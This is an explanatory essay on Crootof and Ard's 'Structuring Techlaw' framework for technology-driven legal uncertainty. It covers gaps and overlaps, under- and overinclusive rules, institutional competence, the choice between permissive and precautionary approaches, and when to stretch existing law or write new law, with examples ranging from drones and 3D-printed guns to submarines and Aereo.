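# Crootof and Ard's "Structuring Techlaw": a framework for legal uncertainty caused by technology

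## Why the framework starts from legal uncertainty and not from new technology

*Structuring Techlaw* (2021), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* by the American law professors Rebecca Crootof (University of Richmond) and BJ Ard (University of Wisconsin), sets out a general method for resolving the legal uncertainty that technology causes. This uncertainty arises when a new device, or a new use for an old one, leaves people unsure what the law requires, whether the rule still makes sense, or who should decide. They intend the method for any technology and any field of law.

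Crootof and Ard use "techlaw", short for "technology law", to mean the study of how law and technology foster, restrict or otherwise shape each other's development. They define technology as any combination of tools, machines, products, processes and techniques that extends human capability, which excludes legal, social and economic systems. The intended users of their method are "legal actors", who make, interpret or enforce legal rules or influence how those rules develop. These include judges, legislators, agency officials, practising lawyers, compliance monitors, treaty negotiators, policy advocates, academics and sovereign states. Someone who exerts purely social pressure, such as by raising an eyebrow at a stranger's clothes, is not a legal actor.

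### The same questions, field by field

Legal scholars usually study one technology within one field of law. They ask, for example, how privacy law, property law, or the law of armed conflict should treat drones. Crootof and Ard think such studies are individually useful, but they argue that the same underlying questions recur and that scholars working in separate fields do not notice, so each group reinvents "the regulatory wheel". At worst, they add, this produces a harmful rule.

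The campaign for "right to repair" laws shows what people gain by noticing that different technologies raise the same legal problem. Farmers wanted to fix their own tractors, hospitals worried about the safety of their equipment, and consumer advocates were angry that Apple's updates had slowed older phones. All of them objected to restrictions on modifying things they had bought, and they joined forces with hackers to change the law. *Technology Law*, Ard and Crootof's coursebook (October 2025 draft), suggests that if someone invented a teleporter, lawmakers could learn about controlling disease from sixteenth-century shipping, and about what happens to rules that depend on a point of sale from 3D printers.

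In the article's scheme, technology creates legal uncertainty through artifacts, actors and activities. Artifacts are new things, such as health and wellness apps. It is unclear who owns the data an app collects and whether the privacy protections of HIPAA, the US health-information law, cover it. Actors are people or bodies that are newly relevant to the law. States developed most international law for themselves, but modern communications and weapons now let companies and armed groups organise, raise funds and use force much as states do. It is unclear how far international law binds these groups. Activities are kinds of conduct that technology has made possible or common. Landing a drone on a neighbour's lawn is trespass, but it is unclear whether flying it over the property day after day is too. Other conduct was already possible but rare. States have always put pressure on each other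 without military force, but cyberoperations now let them do widespread damage from a distance without violence.

### The law of the horse

Crootof and Ard were entering an old dispute about whether technology deserves legal treatment of its own. In his 1996 lecture *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on cyberlaw, the law of the internet, that its subject was a mistake. The title came from a dean of the University of Chicago's law school who was proud that the school offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Many cases concern horse sales, races, veterinary care and kicks, but Easterbrook argued that a course collecting them would be shallow because the principles that decide them belong to property, torts and commercial law. He thought even students planning to work in the horse trade would do better to learn the general rules. He also argued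 that trying to tailor law to cyberspace would be futile because lawyers know little about computers and their predictions are mostly wrong.

Lawrence Lessig replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that we can learn a general lesson from cyberspace, which is that law is only one of several things that regulate behaviour. No law forbids stealing a skyscraper, because its physical form makes the theft impossible. Software constrains people in the same way, so whoever designs it regulates them.

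Technological exceptionalism is the view that some technologies have special features that call for new law or even a new legal regime, while existing law can handle the rest. By the 2010s the debate had turned to robots. Ryan Calo, who had already proposed a federal robotics commission, argued in his 2015 article "Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw" that robotics is exceptional because of its essential qualities. Courts have used the same kind of test to conclude that a technology is not exceptional. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed concerns about taking DNA with a mouth swab because it considered the swab the "21st-century equivalent" of fingerprinting.

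Meg Leta Jones criticized this way of thinking in "Does Technology Drive Law?" (2018). She argued that exceptionalists pay too much attention to a technology's design and too little to how people use it. She also argued that scholars who think technology drives law will always see law as lagging behind, and so accept a degree of irrelevance for themselves.

Crootof and Ard credit Calo with carrying lessons from one technology to another, but disagree with his view that only exceptional technologies warrant it. They agree with Easterbrook that nobody needs a new "Law of X" whenever a technology causes controversy. But they observe that the traditional legal subjects he favors also keep lawyers from sharing lessons. Criminal lawyers work on sentencing algorithms, patent lawyers on AI inventions and military lawyers on autonomous weapons, and each group starts from scratch. Crootof and Ard think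 Easterbrook and Lessig both overlooked a broader subject, the relationship between law and technologies in general.

Calo's view has changed somewhat since 2015. Daniel Gervais, reviewing Calo's book *Law and Technology* (2025) for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, quotes him as now seeing technology as "a contingent bundle of affordances, rather than a stable construct". In a conversation among law teachers that Daniel Solove excerpted in *Teaching AI Law* (2026), Calo said he did not know whether AI raises different questions from other technologies. He still differs from Crootof and Ard, largely in where he starts. His four-step method begins by defining the technology and distinguishing it from others, while theirs begins with the legal uncertainty.

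### The argument, premise by premise

Crootof and Ard first argue that all technologies can raise legal uncertainty, including old and dull ones. Last year's speed limit obviously applies to this year's Honda Civic, but they think it is worth examining why. The answer depends on an analogy between this year's car and last year's, and on a background of safety standards, tort law and product liability that has made cars legally routine. Someone who studies only hard cases never learns what lets a legal system absorb the easy ones. The premise is nearly true by definition, since it counts a doubt nobody ever felt as an uncertainty, but it is useful because it leads researchers to study easy cases as well as hard ones.

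Crootof and Ard follow Jones and the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin in arguing that how much uncertainty a technology causes depends as much on the law and society around it as on its design. For example, US law recognises a landowner's rights in the air up to some height, but courts have not clearly settled what that height is for drones. Drones would cause less uncertainty under a statute that specified the height. If they are right, we cannot predict how much legal difficulty a technology will cause from its features alone. For the same reason, they see no need for a threshold like the one in the "legal disruption" model of Hin-Yan Liu, Matthijs Maas and others, which singles out technologies that upset the foundations of a legal system.

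Crootof and Ard's boldest premise is that "most existing law can be applied to most new technologies most of the time". The inventor of the first "thingamabob", for example, must still obey commercial law when selling it and is liable in tort for hitting someone with it. They contrast this view with the "pacing problem", the idea that law cannot keep up with technology, and treat Gary Marchant's work as the standard account of that problem. They accept that law sometimes lags, but see these cases as exceptions.

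That sentence adapts a famous remark by the international lawyer Louis Henkin, that almost all nations obey almost all international law almost all of the time. Both correct for the tendency to notice dramatic failures and overlook routine successes, but neither rests on a count. A count would be hard to make, because easy cases rarely reach a court or a journal. The premise does refute the idea that new technologies arrive in a legal vacuum, but it supports less optimism than it may seem to, because a rule can clearly cover a new device and still serve its purpose badly.

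Crootof and Ard add that law also shapes technology in advance, through the incentives and social norms under which people develop it. But they recognise that legal actors may have only a short time to act, which Gaia Bernstein calls a "window of opportunity", before habits and investments make both the technology and the law hard to change.

Crootof and Ard therefore conclude that the basic challenge is to "address familiar forms of legal uncertainty in new sociolegal contexts". On this view, a legal actor should ask which form of uncertainty has arisen. The coursebook draft expressly excludes the question "What is new?" from the method. Ard and Crootof argue that this question directs attention to radically new technologies, and so to the occasions when law falls short. Anyone who looks only at those occasions, they argue, will naturally decide that law cannot keep up.

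The exclusion of novelty seems overstated. Looking for new artifacts, newly relevant actors and newly possible activities means looking for what has changed, and the same draft explains that technology raises legal questions because existing law failed to anticipate something about the technology or its use. Novelty remains in the method as a clue to where the law may be uncertain. "Structuring Techlaw" removes the inference that something new needs new law, and the equally quick inference in the other direction.

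### Is this only a theory of legal change?

Very little in these premises is specific to technology. A war, an epidemic or a change in family life can also confront judges with cases that the drafters of a statute never anticipated. Crootof and Ard acknowledge in a footnote that other causes of social change raise some of the same issues, but they argue that few do so "as often or in tandem". They add that readers who remain unconvinced can still apply the framework to other sources of legal uncertainty.

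The reply relies on how constantly technology raises these questions, but the article doesn't compare technology with other causes of change. Crootof and Ard refer to a separate manuscript, then unpublished, for the fuller case. The footnote gives a sensible reason to study these questions together, but it doesn't establish that technology differs in kind from other causes. This hardly matters to a judge or regulator with a problem to solve. It matters more for the standing of techlaw as a field, because a method that works for every source of legal change looks rather like the general legal training Easterbrook recommended.

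### The three steps

In the framework, a legal actor first identifies the uncertainty, which may concern whether and how existing law applies, whether the law serves its purpose, or which institution should decide. The actor then chooses how permissive or precautionary to be, and finally responds by extending existing law, creating new law, or reassessing the whole regulatory regime.

### From draft article to coursebook

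The framework grew out of both teaching and research. According to a post by Ard that Crootof (2025) shared, their course materials began with a seminar they taught with Balkin at Yale Law School in 2016. The first public draft of the article is dated 30 July 2020 and appeared online on 14 September, according to the law and technology blog beSpacific.

Michael Madison reviewed that draft for Jotwell in January 2021, shortly before the journal published the final version. He praised it as a "field guide" and saw its organisation as the contribution, since specialists would already know the details. He noted that Crootof and Ard never applied the framework in full to any case, real or imaginary, and thought it better suited to understanding a problem than to judging one. He also wondered about the emphasis on uncertainty, since some scholars hold that room to contest what the law means is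 essential to the rule of law.

Ard and Crootof's later work partly accommodates his view. They published a handbook chapter, *Legal responses to techlaw uncertainties*, in 2024 and began releasing draft chapters of a coursebook in September 2025. Chapter 1 of the coursebook names the method the "Techlaw Uncertainties methodology" and gives it a more modest aim. They write that legal actors "re-solve" the same questions as circumstances change, rather than finding the best answer for all time, which leaves more room for dispute than the word "resolve" suggests.

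The chapter also describes a full application of the framework to the possibility that a car company might order a car to drive itself away after a missed payment. Crootof started her article on the subject, "Remote Repossession" (2024), from the purpose of repossession law, which is to protect public safety. When she looked for further uncertainties, she found other threatened interests, including a measure of due process and freedom from harm through remote corporate interference. She then weighed a permissive approach against a precautionary one and concluded that these rights needed to be codified in advance, since courts are poorly placed to consider all of them. She concedes that someone could have reached the same conclusions without the framework, but claims that it makes the relevant considerations harder to miss.

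The finished coursebook, *Technology Law*, came out in 2026 and is free to read. In the University of Richmond's 3 September announcement, *Technology and the law* (2026), Crootof describes it as the first coursebook devoted to the subject and keeps the article's premise that different technologies often raise similar legal questions. In the book, she and Ard apply the methodology to railroads, automobiles and smartphones, and to fictional teleporters and replicators.

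## Three kinds of uncertainty: what the law is, what it should be, and who decides

The first step in the method is to identify which kind of legal uncertainty a technology has raised. Crootof and Ard introduce the three kinds with the example of an autonomous vehicle on a highway. Application uncertainty is doubt about what the law is. Lawmakers wrote speed limits for cars with human drivers, so someone has to decide whether the limits apply to a car that drives itself.

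Even if the limit does apply, it may be unclear whether it should. This is normative uncertainty, a doubt about whether the rule still serves its purpose. If lawmakers set the limit because people react too slowly at high speed, it may make little sense for a machine that reacts faster, but if they set it to save fuel or cut pollution, it makes as much sense as before.

Institutional uncertainty is doubt about who should have the power to settle these questions. Every candidate has a weakness. A court can extend the speed limit to the new vehicle, but it cannot rewrite the traffic code. A legislature can rewrite it, but knows less about the policy than a specialist agency does. The federal road safety agency understands roads but is not an expert on robots.

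People often fail to address each other's arguments because they are answering different questions. One person asks whether Uber drivers are "employees" under the law as written, and another asks whether treating them as employees would be fair and efficient. A lawyer could prove that drivers are or aren't employees under current law without settling whether they should be.

Crootof and Ard describe the three kinds of uncertainty as rough groupings. Resolving one uncertainty can create another. A court that reads a statute broadly to avoid gaps may restrict useful conduct. An agency may knowingly leave a gap because it thinks another body should fill it.

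### What the law is: gaps and overlaps

A gap exists when it is unclear whether any existing law applies. An overlap exists when several laws plausibly apply and it is unclear how to reconcile them.

Crootof and Ard give home-made 3D-printed guns as an example of a gap. People could always make their own firearms, but buying one was cheaper and easier, so federal gun control concentrated on sales and transfers. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires manufacturers to hold a licence and make their guns traceable, but defines manufacturers as people who make guns for sale or distribution. With a 3D printer and a downloaded file, almost anyone can now make a gun for personal use.

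The example doesn't quite fit the definition. There is little doubt that the licensing rules don't apply to someone who prints a gun to keep, because the statute's definition excludes that person. The doubt is about whether the rules should apply, which is a normative question. Crootof and Ard come close to saying so in a footnote, where they treat the need to fill a gap as a question of underinclusion. Outer space is a better example, because technology let people act beyond ordinary jurisdictions, and it was unclear what law governed them there.

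Their main example of an overlap concerns DVDs. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans trafficking in tools that decrypt copyrighted works. Congress expected pirates to sell "black box" devices, but these never appeared. Instead, hackers posted decryption code on the internet, while courts were beginning to hold that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a defendant who had distributed code for decrypting DVDs argued that free speech protected his right to do so. The appeals court upheld the ban but accepted that code raises new legal questions because it is both a working tool and a form of expression.

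Conflicts this direct are unusual. The owner of an internet-connected car can obey both parking rules and the copyright rules that apply to the car's software. Cryptocurrency is an intermediate case. Different US regulators have classified it as a currency, a security and a commodity, and each classification brings its own obligations.

The same invention can look like a gap or an overlap depending on who describes it. Crootof and Ard borrow an exercise from the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who asks students to imagine a world with one body of law for houses and another for boats. Then someone invents the houseboat. People live in it, so the housing rules might apply, and it moves on water, so the boating rules might too. A legal actor could resolve this overlap rule by rule, by asking which risks each rule addresses. But houseboats may also cause problems that neither houses nor boats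 do, which makes them look like a gap. Brennan-Marquez based the exercise on a nineteenth-century New York case about whether a steamboat operator was more like an innkeeper or a railroad.

Smart speakers are a practical example of the houseboat problem. If an ordinary speaker stops working, US commercial law lets the buyer claim under an implied warranty for goods. But if the manufacturer remotely switches off a smart speaker's voice service, it is unclear whether the warranty applies, because the buyer bought a good and a service together.

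Crootof and Ard argue that describing such a case as an overlap strengthens the argument for clarifying existing law, while describing it as a gap strengthens the argument for new law. This seems generally right, but people who claim there is a gap do not always want new law. Crootof and Ard note that some claim to stand outside existing law because they want to escape regulation altogether. Airbnb, for example, argues that hotel laws should not apply to it.

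### What the law should be: rules that cover too little or too much

A careful answer to the application question can still have a troubling result. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects, but the experts reasoned that data is not an "object" because nobody can see or touch it. On this reading, the rule protects a local bank branch but not its customers' account records, and it doesn't protect tax or social security records either. Crootof and Ard consider the reading defensible but "substantively problematic".

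Crootof and Ard divide normative problems into two types. A rule is underinclusive when it misses conduct it must cover to serve its purpose, and overinclusive when it needlessly restricts valuable conduct.

The Audio Home Recording Act, a US copyright statute, quickly became underinclusive. Its drafters did not expect people to use computers for music, so the Act does not cover recordings saved on a computer's hard drive. MP3 players copied music to and from hard drives, so the Act did not cover them either. Less than six years after Congress passed it, the Act had no practical effect. In 2020 an appeals court extended the same reasoning to the hard drives in car entertainment systems.

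A rule can also fail to serve its purpose because it names particular actors or assumes particular habits. US privacy laws restrict what libraries and financial institutions may do with personal information, but data aggregators can collect much of the same information from people's browsing. Under the Stored Communications Act, the government needed a warrant to obtain unread emails from a server, but only an administrative subpoena once they were more than 180 days old. That may have been reasonable when people downloaded their mail and deleted it from the server, but most people leave it there now that storage is cheap.

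Underinclusive rules encourage people to look for ways around them. The law professor Dan Burk uses the term "perverse innovation" for technology that obeys the text of a regulation but defeats its purpose. Such rules can also increase harm. Charlie Dunlap, who writes on the law of war, argues that the ban on non-lethal chemical weapons in armed conflict has encouraged soldiers to use more destructive legal weapons.

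Rest rules for truckers show the opposite problem. US regulations require commercial trucks to stop for at least ten hours a day so that the driver can rest. A driverless truck has nobody who needs to rest, so the stop may add time and expense without making the road safer. Yet the law on autonomous vehicles may be too narrow in other respects, for example by requiring too little of the interface between the human and the machine.

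Overinclusion can also come from a change in who does the regulated activity. Congress designed the copyright regime of 1976, including its penalties, for established industries and large-scale pirates. Personal computers then brought ordinary consumers under it, and now even reading an e-book may count as making a copy. When people think a law like this is unfair, they are less willing to obey it and officials are less willing to enforce it. But lawmakers often write bans broadly on purpose, and a ban on lead paint that nobody breaks is a success, since paint makers might return to the cheaper product without it.

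Crootof and Ard distinguish gaps and overlaps, which are problems of interpretation, from underinclusion and overinclusion, which concern whether the law achieves its purpose. Overlapping laws can still be underinclusive. For example, many consumer-protection, cybersecurity and data-protection laws may apply to an autonomous vehicle and together still fail to protect privacy. A gap may also be harmless if whatever the law does not cover causes no problems.

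In moral philosophy, William MacAskill uses "normative uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about which moral principles should guide a decision, even when someone knows all the morally relevant facts. Crootof and Ard instead use the term to mean doubt about whether a rule serves its aims, even when everyone agrees on how it applies. For example, someone with no moral doubts could still be unsure whether a speed limit prevents crashes.

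In *Technology Law*, Crootof and Ard later define normative uncertainty more broadly, as any doubt about which values or policies the law should pursue. This covers cases where there is no existing rule to fail, such as what society should want from teleporters. It also brings the term closer to the philosophers' meaning, since a dispute about values may be a dispute about moral principles. The change is smaller than it looks, because "Structuring Techlaw" already links normative uncertainty with what the law should be and allows that a rule's purpose may need rethinking.

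### Who decides: authority, competence and legitimacy

Crootof and Ard argue that technology creates doubt about who has the authority, competence, and legitimacy to decide, because it makes jurisdictional boundaries less clear and raises hard technical and moral questions together. Authority is the legal power to act, and competence is the knowledge and practical capacity to act well. Legitimacy is the standing to make a decision that others have reason to accept, and it matters most when the facts alone cannot settle it.

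Sometimes no existing body is suited to the job. In the late nineteenth century the public, and the railroads themselves, pressed Congress to address unfair practices in the industry. Congress wanted to regulate shipping rates and, in the paper's account, had the authority to do so, but it lacked the economic expertise to set them and could not monitor them continuously. It considered creating a right to sue over unfair rates, but doubted that generalist courts, working case by case, had the competence or the speed. In 1887 it created a new regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. The choice was controversial. An 1882 House committee report had argued for a commission, while a competing view printed with it held that a rule against discriminatory rates, enforced by courts, would be simpler.

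In other cases there are too many regulators. Crootof and Ard describe a John Deere tractor as a "six-ton piece of software". Ten or more US agencies arguably have some say over it, including the Department of Agriculture, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Communications Commission and the National Security Agency. Their aims can conflict. For instance, a farmer's interest in repairing and modifying the tractor may clash with environmental and safety rules.

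Institutional uncertainty overlaps with the other two kinds. Which agency has power over a tractor's software depends partly on what the statutes mean, and which agency should have it is a policy question. Crootof and Ard acknowledge this by calling institutional questions both descriptive and normative. The category is still useful because a legal actor can know the best answer to a problem but be the wrong body to impose it.

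Crootof and Ard gave this kind of uncertainty only about three pages and left the rest to a companion paper, "Institutional Uncertainties", which was then unpublished. Part of the missing account appeared in Ard's *Making Sense of Legal Disruption* (2022), a short essay on what it means for technology to disrupt law. Ard rejects two common answers. The first is that technology disrupts law when it upsets the balance of power and rights in society, which Ard rejects because it explains little about the role of law itself. The second is that technology disrupts law when it changes legal doctrine. Ard rejects this because a healthy legal system changes its doctrine all the time, and because it does not explain why some doctrinal problems are harder than others.

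Ard argues that disruption arises when the ordinary processes of making, enforcing and updating law cannot easily resolve a problem. It results from a mismatch between the questions that technology raises and the authority, competence and legitimacy of existing institutions. In the article, he and Crootof had seen no need to label some technologies "legally disruptive". His essay keeps the word but treats disruption as dependent on institutions, so the same invention could disrupt the law in one country but hardly at all in another.

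This partly explains why certain problems are hard, but it doesn't give a legislator a way to weigh a court's legitimacy against an agency's expertise. *Technology Law* keeps the same three criteria and leaves the finer distinctions between the kinds of uncertainty to its second chapter. Its first chapter contains one institutional judgment, Crootof's conclusion about courts and remote repossession. In 2026 she told the University of Richmond that one of the finished book's recurring questions is which institutions are "best equipped" to answer the others.

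### Disagreement about purpose

Whether a rule covers too much or too little depends on what it is for, and people disagree about that. US police need a warrant to search a home but not to search a vehicle, and much police work has shifted to vehicle stops. Someone who thinks the warrant requirement should protect privacy equally in both places will consider it underinclusive, while someone who thinks people expect less privacy in a car will find the distinction sensible.

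The history of accident law raises the same difficulty. In early American cases, injured people mainly had to prove that the defendant had caused their injury. Industrial machinery then caused so many injuries that courts began to require proof of carelessness as well, possibly in part to protect young industries. Crootof and Ard describe this as a response to *perceived* overinclusion. The word "perceived" is important because an injured worker could have thought the new rule too narrow just as reasonably as a factory owner might have thought the old one too broad.

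Crootof and Ard concede that whether a rule looks ineffective depends on the interpreter's view of its purpose, and that their examples use possible purposes they do not necessarily endorse. They respond that people disagree about purpose anyway, and that an apparently neutral reading of the text often hides the disagreement. Asking separately what the law is and what it should be makes the value judgment easier to see. For example, some critics of facial recognition want it to be equally accurate for every demographic group, while others think it gives its users so much power that nobody should use it. Better accuracy would satisfy only the first critics. The framework can help explain why, but it cannot settle which critics are right.

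A harder problem is that lawyers often use a rule's purpose to decide what it means. Crootof and Ard acknowledge that courts may reject a plausible reading if it leads to an absurd result, and that US courts have more freedom to do so with judge-made law than with statutes. The Tallinn experts could have relied on the aim of protecting civilians to read "object" as including bank records. They would then have resolved the normative problem through interpretation. Which kind of uncertainty a case presents therefore depends partly on a theory of interpretation, and Crootof and Ard do not choose one.

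### The value of unsettled law

In his Jotwell review, Michael Madison drew on two groups of scholars to question the emphasis on uncertainty. One group values the unpredictability that human judgment brings to law. The other defends people's freedom to contest what the law means, and fears that some new technologies threaten it.

He cited the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt for the argument about contestation. COHUBICOL's *Conclusions*, from Hildebrandt's research project on law and computation, argues that a norm nobody can challenge in court is not law but "discipline, management or administration".

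Crootof and Ard see some uncertainty as useful. They write that gaps are "sometimes generative", because a gap can leave room for innovation or make an interpreter think harder about a rule, and they make a similar point about overlaps. They also don't regard gaps and overlaps as failures of lawmaking; a legislature could not reasonably be expected to write rules for houseboats before houseboats existed.

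This is only a partial reply. Crootof and Ard value uncertainty for what it leads to, such as a new product or a better rule, whereas the scholars Madison had in mind value the chance to contest a rule even when its meaning seems settled. One of the article's examples supports those scholars' view. Internet-connected devices let companies detect breaches of their terms in real time, including breaches of terms they previously could not enforce. Some car rental companies, for example, use GPS trackers to check whether customers have driven outside the permitted area. Crootof and Ard discuss this as a danger of overinclusive rules, but the customer also loses something if the company can act on a breach before anyone can argue about whether the term is fair.

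The two positions are partly compatible. For COHUBICOL, legal certainty includes both the freedom to contest a norm and a final interpretation by an independent court. Ard and Crootof's later description of their method as repeatedly "re-solving" questions is close to this view.

Uncertainty also benefits some people more than others. *Regulating emerging technologies*, a preprint on the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reports that smaller firms preferred legal certainty, while larger and more influential AI developers often preferred uncertainty. This evidence comes from a single drafting process and concerns what firms wanted, not what citizens can challenge in court. Still, it is a reason to ask who gains from a legal gap before leaving it open.

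## Choosing how cautious to be and whether to stretch, write or rethink law

Once legal actors know which uncertainty a technology has raised, Crootof and Ard would have them examine their assumptions about how to regulate technology before looking for a legal remedy. They argue that people who make or interpret law already have such assumptions, often without noticing them, and that these assumptions help determine who is harmed when the law is wrong.

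The permissive approach is to presume against new regulation until someone shows that a specific harm is likely and serious enough to justify it. The precautionary approach is to presume in favour of restricting a technology until someone shows that it is safe or that its benefits outweigh its risks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a precautionary approach to new drugs, since a company must produce evidence that a drug is safe before selling it. Bans and moratoriums are also precautionary. The two approaches are ends of a spectrum, and the same person may be relaxed about self-driving cars but terrified of autonomous weapons.

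Crootof and Ard avoid relying on the better-known "precautionary principle" because people disagree about what it requires. In the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. The strongest version would ban a technology until someone had firmly established its safety.

### Who has to ask for change

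Waiting can keep lawmakers from writing rules for a technology that never arrives. In the late 1960s and 1970s, international lawyers expected weather-modification technology soon, and some proposed entirely new legal regimes for it. In Crootof and Ard's account, the technology never materialised, so the effort would have been wasted. Waiting also lets lawmakers see how people use a technology. But a late rule can achieve less, even if it is better informed. Many internet-connected appliances, voting machines and satellites are vulnerable to hacking because nobody regulated their security early on, and their owners are now unwilling to pay for an overhaul.

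Their more original argument is about who must campaign to change the rules. Under a permissive approach, it is the people whom the technology harms. Public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics, predicts that a large group whose members each have little at stake will organise less well than a small group whose members have a lot at stake. In the case of leaded petrol, experts recognised the risks to public health as early as the 1920s, but industry lobbyists delayed regulation for more than 50 years, partly by obscuring data on lead's harms.

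Political power matters as well as numbers. Deepfakes (artificially generated videos) threatened politicians, and Congress acted about a year after the public first heard of them. It required the Director of National Intelligence to tell the congressional intelligence committees about foreign deepfakes aimed at US elections. Accused people who have to wear GPS ankle monitors also lose privacy, but Crootof and Ard think they are less likely to get a remedy. The draft of *Technology Law* adds that a group's ability to mobilise also depends on its access to information. This helps explain the case of lead, since people can hardly organise against a harm that an industry has hidden from them.

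A precautionary approach puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to sell or use the technology. Regulators' mistakes should be easier to correct when they are too cautious than when they are too trusting, because the maker of a wrongly blocked safe product is losing money and has a strong reason to prove them wrong, while the victims of a wrongly allowed dangerous one may never organise.

This seems right, but a company has just as much reason to argue that its product is safe when it isn't. Precaution therefore depends on a regulator that can tell good evidence from bad. The people harmed by a delay can also be as scattered as the victims of lead. Some cancer patients will die while a treatment that would have helped them is tested further. Crootof and Ard acknowledge this harm, and add that the FDA's caution about irradiating food may have prevented a significant reduction in deaths from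 bacterial infection.

Some scholars, including Robert Hahn and Cass Sunstein, would rather weigh costs and benefits than start from a presumption either way. Crootof and Ard reply that the analysis takes time, and that someone has to decide what the law will be in the meantime. Choosing not to regulate until the analysis is complete amounts to the permissive approach. Their reply shows that nobody can avoid choosing a starting position, but not that the position should be precautionary or that cost-benefit analysis is a bad way to decide once the results are in.

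Crootof and Ard do not give a formula for choosing how cautious to be. Serious or irreversible threats favour precaution, but they think it would be impractical to take this approach to every technology because there are too many small innovations to review. A legal actor should also ask who would suffer if the initial choice were wrong, and whether those people could get it changed.

### Caution does not determine the response

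Crootof and Ard treat how cautious to be about a technology as a separate choice from whether to rely on existing law or write new law. Congress took a permissive approach to the early internet by writing new law that limited the liability of online services for libellous or infringing material that their users posted. A military legal adviser could be precautionary without any new law, by reasoning that the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons covers autonomous weapons that cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

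The three possible responses are to stretch existing law, create new law, and reassess a whole regulatory regime. Legal actors often combine them, but few are free to use all three. A legislature can write a new code, while a judge must usually work by analogy. But when a common-law court extends an old rule to a new case, it in effect makes a rule for later cases.

### Stretching existing law

Legal actors overwhelmingly prefer to stretch existing law. Doing so takes less effort, and it lets people who disagree about a law's ultimate purpose agree about a particular case. Finding the right analogy is difficult, however. Building on Balkin's work, Crootof and Ard tell legal actors to look for a technology's "legally salient characteristics", the traits that matter to the legal question at hand. For example, wagons and cars both have four wheels, which may matter a great deal under a statute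 on axle standards but not at all under one on speed limits.

*American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014) shows how much a ruling can depend on the choice of analogy. Aereo rented its customers small antennas that recorded broadcast television and sent it to their devices over the internet. The US Supreme Court had to decide whether this infringed copyright. Aereo's lawyers stressed that customers could watch when they liked, and compared the service to a home antenna and a video recorder, which earlier cases had found lawful. The majority stressed that Aereo was profiting from other people's content, and compared it to cable television, which would infringe. The dissenters compared Aereo to a copy shop that hands out library cards. On that view, the customers did the copying, so the company was not responsible for any infringement.

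Each of the three comparisons rests on a real trait of the service, and which trait matters depends partly on the purpose of copyright law. Crootof and Ard concede that this choice has "an inescapable element of subjectivity", and they don't say which side in *Aereo* had the better analogy. They advise explaining why a trait matters, considering alternatives, admitting what the analogy leaves out, and revisiting it as circumstances change. This should make a weak analogy easier to attack, though two careful judges could follow the advice and still disagree.

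The same machine can call for different analogies on different legal questions. A conventional weapon is a reasonable analogy for an autonomous weapon when deciding how armies may lawfully use it, but a poor one when deciding who should be held responsible for its accidents. An autonomous weapon can act independently, and the threat of punishment cannot deter it. Child soldiers and animals used in combat share those traits, but international criminal law cannot hold either liable. Crootof has therefore argued that the accountability problem needs new law.

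A poor analogy can last a long time. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and the London Protocol of 1936 applied the rules for surface warships to submarines. Those rules required a warship to ensure the safety of an enemy merchant ship's passengers and crew before disabling it. Submarines were too small to take these people aboard and could not safely escort an enemy ship to port. Navies widely ignored the requirement during the Second World War. The treaties still technically bind their parties, who must resort to what Crootof and Ard call "unfortunate legal gymnastics" to justify their conduct.

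Crootof and Ard treat the submarine treaties as a case where drafters overlooked relevant differences. But someone who wanted to keep submarines away from merchant ships altogether might have thought a rule that submarines couldn't obey was a good one. On that reading, the analogy produced the intended rule and enforcement failed. Even so, the example shows how hard an unworkable rule can be to remove once states have put it in a treaty.

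Entrenchment can also happen because people build on an analogy that partly works. Disability advocates treated the internet as a "place" so that US rules on "places" of public accommodation would apply to websites. This helped make websites more accessible, but may have distracted the advocates from the rest of the internet's infrastructure. Some AI researchers have borrowed the case for open publication from software security, where people often disclose flaws so that others can fix them. Drawing on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, Crootof and Ard warn that this leaves out how easy it is to patch software, and that open publication in AI may therefore favour malicious users.

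### Writing new law

When no analogy is good enough, lawmakers may write new law, and they usually want it to last. Crootof and Ard think this leads to two questionable habits. The first is that lawmakers tend to assume a rule is better if it is hard to amend, although such a rule is also hard to repair. Lawmakers can plan for later changes instead. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless they renew it, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act provides for a review every three years at which people can ask for exemptions from its ban on breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works.

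The other habit is to prefer tech-neutral rules, which apply whatever technology someone uses, over tech-specific rules, which lawmakers tailor to a technology, its users or a particular use. Crootof and Ard place these at the ends of a spectrum. In their example, a park rule could ban using AK-47s, using guns, using weapons, or any activity that might hurt others.

The ban on AK-47s is the clearest rule because any visitor can tell what it forbids, but it doesn't cover other rifles. A ban on guns would cover those but not crossbows. A ban on weapons would cover crossbows, but a police officer would have to decide whether a picnic knife or a baseball bat counts. A ban on activities that might hurt others would cover weapons nobody has invented yet, but it might also cover cycling and tree climbing, and visitors would have little idea what it allowed until somebody enforced it.

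Tech-neutral and tech-specific rules tend to create different kinds of uncertainty. Tech-neutral rules are more likely to overlap with other laws and to restrict too much. Tech-specific rules are more likely to leave gaps and cover too little, but they can also become too broad as a technology changes. For example, New York still requires public passenger elevators to have a seat for the operator, though elevators no longer need operators. Tech-neutral rules can become outdated too. An old property doctrine extended a landowner's rights "up to the heavens". It named no technology, but it assumed that nobody could make practical use of the air, and US courts abandoned it after the aeroplane arrived.

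The choice also affects who has power later. A tech-specific rule keeps decisions with the legislature or agency that wrote it. States often draft weapons treaties narrowly because they don't want a later interpreter to extend a ban to weapons they might develop. A tech-neutral rule gives more power to judges, prosecutors and the regulated companies, who may use it in ways its drafters never intended. Airbnb, for example, has challenged limits on short-term rentals under a US law meant to protect online speech. Tech-specific rules also carry a political risk, because a well-informed industry can get one passed without much public notice. In 2013, after intensive lobbying, California created a legal category for ride-hailing companies that carried fewer obligations than its taxi laws.

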